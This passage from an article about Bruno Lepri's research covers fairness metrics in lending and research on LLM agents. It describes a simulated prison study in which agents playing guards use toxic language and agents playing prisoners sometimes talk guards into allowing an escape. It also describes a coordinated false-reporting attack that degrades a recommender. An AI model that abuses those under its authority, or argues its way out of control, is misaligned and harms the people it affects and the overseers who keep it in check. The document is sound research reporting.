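Ignoring group membership can also lead to mistakes. Lepri and colleagues borrowed an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and her co-authors, in which the most talented students in one culture study engineering, while those in another study finance. An employer from the second culture who favours finance graduates and ignores which culture applicants come from will overlook the best candidates from the first.

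Researchers have therefore tried to define fairness by its results. Three of the definitions in Lepri's papers are:

- **Statistical parity:** the lender approves the same share of each group.
- **Individual fairness:** the lender treats similar people similarly. In Dwork's version, the difference in how the lender treats two people can be no greater than the distance between them on an agreed measure of similarity. Someone has to choose that measure.
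- **Equality of opportunity:** in the version by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, the lender approves the same share of each group's creditworthy applicants, meaning those who would repay.

An invented example shows how these definitions conflict. A lender has 100 applicants from group A, of whom 80 would repay, and 100 from group B, of whom 50 would. Suppose the lender can predict perfectly who will repay.

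| | Approve 65 in each group | Approve everyone who would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rates in A and B | 65% and 65% | 80% and 50% |
| Creditworthy applicants approved in A and B | 81% and 100% | 100% and 100% |
| Wrong decisions out of 200 | 30 | 0 |

Approving 65 people in each group achieves statistical parity, but the lender has to turn away 15 people in group A who would have repaid and lend to 15 in group B who would not. Approving exactly those who would repay avoids all mistakes and satisfies equality of opportunity, but the two groups then have unequal approval rates. It also satisfies individual fairness if "similar" means equally likely to repay.

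The second policy is not necessarily fairer. If fewer people in group B can repay because of past discrimination in jobs or schooling, accurate decisions will preserve the disadvantage, and refusing credit may make it worse. The political scientist John Roemer, whom the papers cite, held that society should compensate people for inequalities arising from the circumstances of their birth. Someone who agrees might accept some bad loans for the sake of parity, or prefer to address the cause through public policy.

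Real lenders cannot predict perfectly, which creates a further conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues considered three conditions for scores that estimate the chance of an outcome, here repayment:

- **Calibration within groups:** among people with a score of 0.7, about 70% repay, in each group.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people who will repay have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people who will not repay also have the same average score in both groups.

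They proved that no method can meet all three except in special cases. The numbers from the loan example show why. Let x be the average score of people who will repay and y the average score of those who will not. The two balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to the share of the group that repays:

Group A: 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.8, so y = 4(1 − x)

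Group B: 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5, so y = 1 − x

Both equations hold only if x = 1 and y = 0, which means perfect prediction. If the groups had the same repayment rate, the equations would be identical and the conflict would disappear. With imperfect predictions and unequal rates, the lender has to give up at least one of the conditions.

Much of this research followed a dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending for American courts. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that the software was more likely to label black defendants than white ones as future offenders, although its overall accuracy was similar for both. Lepri and colleagues concluded that choosing a measure of fairness means committing to a moral and political philosophy. They contrasted John Rawls, who held that equally talented and motivated people should have the same prospects wherever they start in society,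 with Robert Nozick, who they said feared that removing existing biases could harm new groups.

Even a well-chosen measure can fail if the model predicts the wrong thing. The 2021 article describes an American healthcare algorithm that used the cost of patients' care to represent how ill they were. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

### Objections and the tension with his own work

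The proposals include no rule for resolving conflicts between the requirements. The papers acknowledge that an accurate model may be hard to explain and that a company may have a legitimate reason to keep its algorithm secret. Privacy and fairness can also conflict. Hardt's method for removing discrimination requires data on each person's protected group, which people may have good reason to withhold.

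Lepri and his co-authors proposed that researchers from law, philosophy and machine learning work with policymakers and citizens to develop suitable measures for each task. This is reasonable, since the right balance for a cancer test may be wrong for a loan, but it doesn't settle who decides when a bank, its regulator and its customers disagree.

Ryan (2024) made a more general criticism in *We're only human after all*, which used the ideas of the philosopher Michel Foucault to examine the literature on human-centred AI and quoted Lepri's work. Ryan argued that people already design AI for human purposes, so the "machine-centred" approach that this literature opposes is a straw man. He also called the label a form of "human-washing" that companies can adopt without changing anything. That charge applies more to the label than to Lepri's papers, which set out specific requirements. However,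 the papers set no thresholds for compliance, so a company could endorse those requirements without meeting them.

Ryan also thought it inconsistent to blame human bias for AI's harms and then ask for more human control. The two positions are compatible if the people who check a system are independent of those who built it, though they may still miss its errors. His deeper objection was that the harm often begins with sorting people into categories at all, which more human control would not prevent. He admitted that Foucault offers little guidance on what to do instead.

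The objection to sorting people applies to Lepri's own applied work. The 2021 article warns about psychological targeting, in which companies infer people's personalities from their data and use the results to influence them. It mentions the Cambridge Analytica scandal and lists Lepri's 2012 work on phone contacts among the studies that infer such profiles. It does not discuss Profilio, the profiling company he co-founded. *The Tyranny of Data* presents his research on crime hotspots as an example of using data for the public good, but warns a few pages later that predictive policing can lead police to target low-income African-American neighbourhoods.

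Lepri and colleagues proposed that algorithms for the public good should use personal information only with explicit consent, analyse data in aggregated and anonymised form, and be tested in living labs. The Trento living lab met the consent condition, and the London crime study met the aggregation condition.

These safeguards protect the people who supply the data better than the people whom the decisions affect. Aggregation can hide who lives in a suspected hotspot, but the residents, unlike the members of a living lab, never agreed to take part. A job applicant may agree to a personality assessment only because refusing would end the application. Individual consent also cannot solve a case described in the papers, in which credit card companies cut customers' credit limits because other people who used the same shops had poor repayment records.

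Binding rules could decide some of these questions, but in Europe many do not apply yet. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has applied since 2018, and Lepri and his co-authors cited it for a "right to an explanation". The EU's AI Act, which the European Commission also describes as human-centric, adds duties for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed those duties to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026).

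## Experiments on AI agents, bias and human oversight

Lepri's early studies used models to study people. Since about 2024, his group has also experimented on the models themselves to study how they behave in a role, how they guess facts about a person, when they should consult an expert and how users can manipulate them. Part of this work concerns LLM agents, which are large language models that have a role or goal and act or converse over several steps. Lepri co-wrote the four main papers but is not the first author of any of them.

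### A guard and a prisoner

In 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo had college students play guards and prisoners in a mock prison at Stanford University. He ended the experiment after the guards abused the prisoners, and psychologists still argue about what it showed. Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2025), in *I Want to Break Free!*, used this setting for conversations between two LLM agents. They wanted to see what happens when one agent has authority over another, because much of the earlier research had paired agents of equal standing. They weren't trying to reproduce Zimbardo's results or compare models with people.

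The guard wrote ten messages and the prisoner nine, with the guard speaking first and last. Both received a description of the prison and rules for the conversation, such as speaking in the first person. Each also had private instructions. The guard's goal was always to maintain order and control, and the prisoner's was either to get an extra hour in the yard or to escape. Four of the five personality combinations paired an abusive or respectful guard with a rebellious or peaceful prisoner. In the fifth, which the researchers called "blank", neither agent had a personality description. Some prompts also mentioned the Stanford experiment or warned of toxic language. These options gave 40 scenarios for each model, and the researchers ran each one ten times.

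The published study covers six models and 2,400 conversations. In the first version, which has the same title, Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2024) tested five of those models: Llama 3, Orca 2, Command R, Mixtral and Mistral 2. They later added GPT-4.1.

Human annotators recorded whether the prisoner got what it wanted, and when. To measure anti-social behaviour, the researchers used the classifier ToxiGen-RoBERTa to estimate the probability that each message was toxic, and OpenAI's moderation tool to score harassment and violence. They counted a message as anti-social if its score was above 0.5, and checked their results against average scores.

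Many conversations broke down before there was anything to measure. Mixtral failed in 72.75% of its conversations and Mistral 2 in 90.5%, most often because an agent took over the other's role, as when a guard asked to be released. The researchers excluded both models. The first version gives these results for the other three, with failed conversations left out of the last three rows:

| | Llama 3 | Command R | Orca 2 |
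|---|---|---|---|
| Failed conversations | 13.25% | 1.5% | 37% |
| Prisoner won yard time | 65.3% | 50.5% | 23% |
| Prisoner persuaded the guard to allow an escape | 3.4% | 5% | 6.5% |
| Prisoner with escape as its goal never tried | 90.9% | 68.1% | 47.9% |

Escape was rare partly because most prisoners never asked for it. Among those that tried to achieve their goal, the odds of success (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure) were 9.3 times as high for yard time as for escape. If 20% of escape attempts worked, for example, about 70% of attempts to get yard time would have worked.

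The agents' personalities also affected whether the prisoner's request succeeded. Compared with a pair given no personalities, a respectful guard and a peaceful prisoner had 3.1 times the odds of success, while an abusive guard cut the odds by more than three quarters regardless of the prisoner's personality. Most successful prisoners persuaded the guard within their first three messages.

FBK's article *I Want to Break Free!* (2026), which includes an interview with the study's lead author, Gian Maria Campedelli, gives the advantage of yard time in the published version as 35 times, presumably also an odds ratio. That is far above the first version's 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 16.3. The direction of the effect is clear, but its size depends heavily on which models the researchers include, and the first estimate was based on only about two dozen successful escapes.

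Campedelli told FBK that the models seemed almost to weigh costs and benefits, since an hour in the yard is a reasonable request and escape is not. A simpler explanation is that the models may have followed a pattern in stories and news reports, where guards sometimes grant small favours but very rarely let a prisoner escape.

Toxic language depended mostly on the guard. Compared with the blank conversations, the share of toxic messages was 25 percentage points higher with an abusive guard and 12 points lower with a respectful one. The prisoner's goal changed the share by less than two points. Peaceful prisoners also seemed to raise the guard's toxicity by seven points, and Campedelli and colleagues suggested that submissiveness may encourage abuse, but the design cannot support this because a peaceful prisoner never met a blank guard and half of the peaceful prisoners met an abusive one.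 It is safer to compare abusive with respectful guards, whose conversations differed by about 38 points, and rebellious with peaceful prisoners, whose conversations differed by about 8.

The researchers also tested whether one agent's anti-social messages helped predict the other's next message. They found a significant link in at most a quarter of conversations and concluded that the agents were not reacting to each other. The evidence for this conclusion is weak, because with nine or ten messages per agent the test would miss many real effects, and chance alone would produce a significant result in only about 5% of conversations.

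Toxic language also appeared in the blank conversations, where nobody had told the guard to be abusive. FBK concluded that simply giving an AI a position of power can produce toxic behaviour. However, every conversation was between a guard and a prisoner. The study did not test two equals, or an unequal pair in another setting, such as a manager and an employee, so it cannot separate the effect of authority from that of the prison. The models had probably also learned from many accounts of brutal guards, including Zimbardo's. Mentioning his experiment in the prompt made little difference, but a model could recognise the situation without that mention.

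Deployed agents may also use tools, work for days and affect real people, whereas the guard and prisoner could only exchange 19 messages. The models date from 2023 to 2025, and current ones are much more capable. The study is therefore more useful for deciding what to test than for estimating how often deployed agents will turn abusive. A developer who gives an agent authority and a forceful personality has good reason to test that combination, and also to test the agent with authority but no specified personality. The team plans experiments closer to real use, such as a negotiation between an agent seeking information and one protecting sensitive data.

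### Stereotypes in shopping data

Lepri has long studied what people's records reveal about them. In *The LLM Wears Prada*, Luca, Beneduce and colleagues (2025) examined how language models answer this question. They used the Amazon purchase histories of 1,781 women and 1,668 men in the United States who had donated their data and said they did not share their accounts. They asked five models (Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, QwQ 32B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to predict each buyer's gender and briefly explain the answer.

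Their F1 scores were between 0.67 and 0.70. F1 combines how often a model is right when it assigns someone to a group with how much of that group it finds. These scores are modest, since tossing a coin would give about 0.5 and, if the score were for women alone, answering "female" every time would give 0.68.

Anyone who guesses gender from shopping has to rely on differences between what men and women buy, so an association between a product and a gender is not in itself an error. The researchers therefore checked the models' associations against real purchases. For each type of product they calculated an odds ratio:

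OR = [w / (1 − w)] ÷ [m / (1 − m)]

Here w is the share of women who bought the product and m is the share of men. They calculated it once with the buyers' reported genders and once with the genders a model had predicted. Some associations, such as bras with women, appeared in both calculations. But all five models linked DVD players with men, although the real odds of having bought one were about six times as high for women as for men. The opposite error occurred with medical supplies, which were linked with women although men had the higher odds of having bought them.

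The models' lists matched the real ones less closely for women than for men. Of the products on either a model's list or the real one, 57% to 62% were on both for men and 46% to 50% for women. Some of the real associations may be due to chance, since the researchers tested many product types, some with only a few dozen entries.

The explanations were also inconsistent. Gemma described books as gender-neutral when it classified one man as a woman, then gave books as a reason for classifying another man as a woman. Lepri's work on graph networks found that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, so the comparison with real purchases is stronger evidence than the explanations.

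In a second run, the researchers added a request for an unbiased answer that did not rely on stereotypes. F1 fell by only 0.008 on average. Gemma's strongest associations became less predictable (socks with men, tea with women). Its explanations became more cautious, but one still referred to "items often purchased by men", such as electronic cables. The share of cases without a usable answer ranged from 2.2% for QwQ to 7.1% for GPT-4o.

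The instruction could not remove what the models had learned in training, and it conflicted with the task. A model told to guess someone's gender from a shopping list must either generalise about men and women or decline to guess. So the experiment shows that one extra sentence is a poor safeguard when a system's purpose is to profile people. It is weaker evidence about tasks where gender is irrelevant, such as summarising a job application. Luca and colleagues recommended more varied training data and fine-tuning against bias, but did not test either.

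### When a model should ask a person

Having an expert check every answer would catch some of these errors, but experts' time is limited. One established method, learning to defer, trains a model to decide some cases itself and hand the rest to a person. In *To Ask or Not to Ask*, Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) pointed out that this method wastes information when the model and the person know different things.

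In a medical version of their example, a patient needs one of four treatments, and the right one depends on two yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be true or false. The model can detect the first from the patient's vital signs, and the doctor learns the second by talking to the patient.

| | Second fact false | Second fact true |
|---|---|---|
| First fact false | Treatment A | Treatment C |
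| First fact true | Treatment B | Treatment D |

The model and the doctor can each narrow the choice to two treatments, so each is right half the time. Using the vital signs to decide which of them should handle the patient does not improve this accuracy. But if the model queries the doctor for the second fact, it can choose correctly every time.

The researchers' alternative, learning to ask, needs two predictors. The standard one, f, uses only the ordinary data x. The enriched one, g, also uses the expert's input h, which could be an opinion, a test result or a statement of how sure the expert is. A selector decides whether to ask before it sees the expert's input. Pugnana and colleagues proved that the best rule is to ask when

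expected error of f(x) − expected error of g(x, h) > τ

The threshold τ is set as low as the limit on questions allows. The model then requests advice on the cases where it should help most, which may not be the cases where the model is least certain. Suppose advice would reduce the chance of error from 40% to 35% for one patient and from 20% to 5% for another. If the doctor has time to answer only one question, it should be about the second patient.

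The researchers tried two ways to train the system. When they trained the enriched predictor first, the system relied on it too much, which left the standard predictor weak. Adding a penalty for each question largely fixed this. Training all the parts together mostly avoided the problem.

The researchers tested the system on about 4,400 chest X-rays. At least three physicians had checked each one for four conditions, and the task was to say whether the patient was free of all four. No doctor took part in the tests, so the researchers simulated an expert from the physicians' recorded answers. When the expert said only "healthy" or "not healthy", asking the expert worked about as well as deferring to them. When the expert instead gave the share of physicians who had reported each condition, asking was up to about 5% more accurate than deferring.

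That comparison gives the new method an advantage, because its richer input pooled the opinions of several physicians while the deferral system received one simulated verdict. With the richer input, the combined system beat both the expert alone and the machine alone only when it consulted the expert in at least 95% of cases, so it saved doctors little time.

In learning to ask, the expert supplies information and the enriched predictor gives the answer, whereas deferral leaves the final decision to the expert in the cases handed over. Learning to ask may be more accurate, but it isn't oversight unless a hospital also lets the doctor overrule the result. The European projects TANGO and ELIAS helped fund the research. TANGO's planned trials with surgical teams and loan officers could show how people respond to being asked for information this way.

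### Users who act together

Ordinary users also correct AI systems, for example by pressing "Not Interested" under a video. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), which Lepri co-wrote, introduced a recommender that uses these reports to guarantee a limit on unwanted content. *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) examined how an organised group could exploit it. Several of the co-authors work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. EU law requires very large platforms to assess the risk of coordinated manipulation, and the researchers presented their work as an audit to carry out before deploying such a system.

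The recommender estimates the risk that a user will report each video and filters out those above a cutoff. It sets the cutoff using a calibration group of users, filtering just enough to keep the average share of unwanted videos below a target, α. It replaces the filtered videos with ones the user has already watched and not reported.

Now suppose that K of the Q users in the calibration group conspire to report videos they don't object to. If r is the average share of their recommendations that they report, the expected share of unwanted videos for everyone else is at most

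max(0, α − r × K / (Q + 1))

If the target is 2% and 40 of 3,999 users report everything they see, the limit for the others falls to 1%. Ordinary users then see less unwanted content, but they also lose videos they would have liked, because the system filters much more strictly. On Kuaishou, the Chinese video platform that supplied the data, genuine reports are extremely rare, so a few determined users can outweigh everyone else.

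In simulations with the Kuaishou data, a group making up 1% of users lowered the quality of other people's recommendations by up to 20%, as measured by nDCG, which is higher when relevant items are nearer the top of the list. In the most damaging attack, up to 80% of recommendations were videos people had already seen.

These are worst cases, in which the group reports the videos that the system scores as least risky. Outsiders normally cannot see those scores. When 0.2% of users each reported a tenth of the videos they saw, the worst-case attack reduced nDCG by about 10%, while an attack based on publicly visible like counts, targeting videos with many likes, reduced it by about 2%.

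The group could not suppress a chosen topic by reporting videos with its tag. This reduced the tag's visibility no more than reporting the same number of videos at random, because the cutoff depends on how many videos people report, not which ones. However, the researchers recalculated only the cutoff and did not retrain the recommender. The targeted topic might become less visible on a platform that also retrained its risk model on the false reports.

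De Toni and colleagues proposed a separate cutoff for each user, so that one person's reports no longer restrict what others see. This reduced the damage in their tests, though most people give such a system very little feedback. Coordination can also be benign. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, a game-theoretic analysis from 2025, found that users who deliberately interact with niche content can improve recommendations for the minority who like it, with very little effect on overall accuracy. A platform that blocks all coordinated activity would lose this benefit.

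### Cooperative AI and views on risk

AI@TN is a research programme that FBK coordinates with the University of Trento and other local partners. The provincial government approved the agreement in December 2021, according to its *Verbale di deliberazione della Giunta provinciale*, and the news site labusa.info put the extra funding at €1.2 million over 2022 and 2023. FBK described the aim as AI that understands people, can make itself understood and balances autonomy with interaction. Lepri and Laura Ferrarotti, from his lab, wrote *AI@TN: study of Cooperative AI frameworks* with Riccardo Gallotti and Lucila Alvarez-Zuzek of another FBK group. The study used a model that simulates the brain to investigate how people cooperate. The province funded it, and FBK presented it in October 2025.

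The papers Lepri has co-written mostly deal with harms more immediate than loss of control, such as discrimination, abusive language and manipulation. Researchers who focus on loss of control worry that highly capable systems could pursue goals nobody intended and that people might be unable to correct or stop them. Lepri's remarks at the launch of the ELLIS unit in Trento, quoted in University of Trento's *Artificial intelligence, Trentino unit of Ellis started*, were about research topics, including "social and cooperative artificial intelligence", rather than loss of control.

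The two sets of concerns overlap in the prison study's ethics statement, where Campedelli, Lepri and colleagues called for safeguards that monitor models and can halt harmful behaviour as it occurs. The researchers assigned the prisoner the goal of escaping, and it only had to talk another model into agreeing, so the escapes are not evidence that AI systems would try to evade human control.
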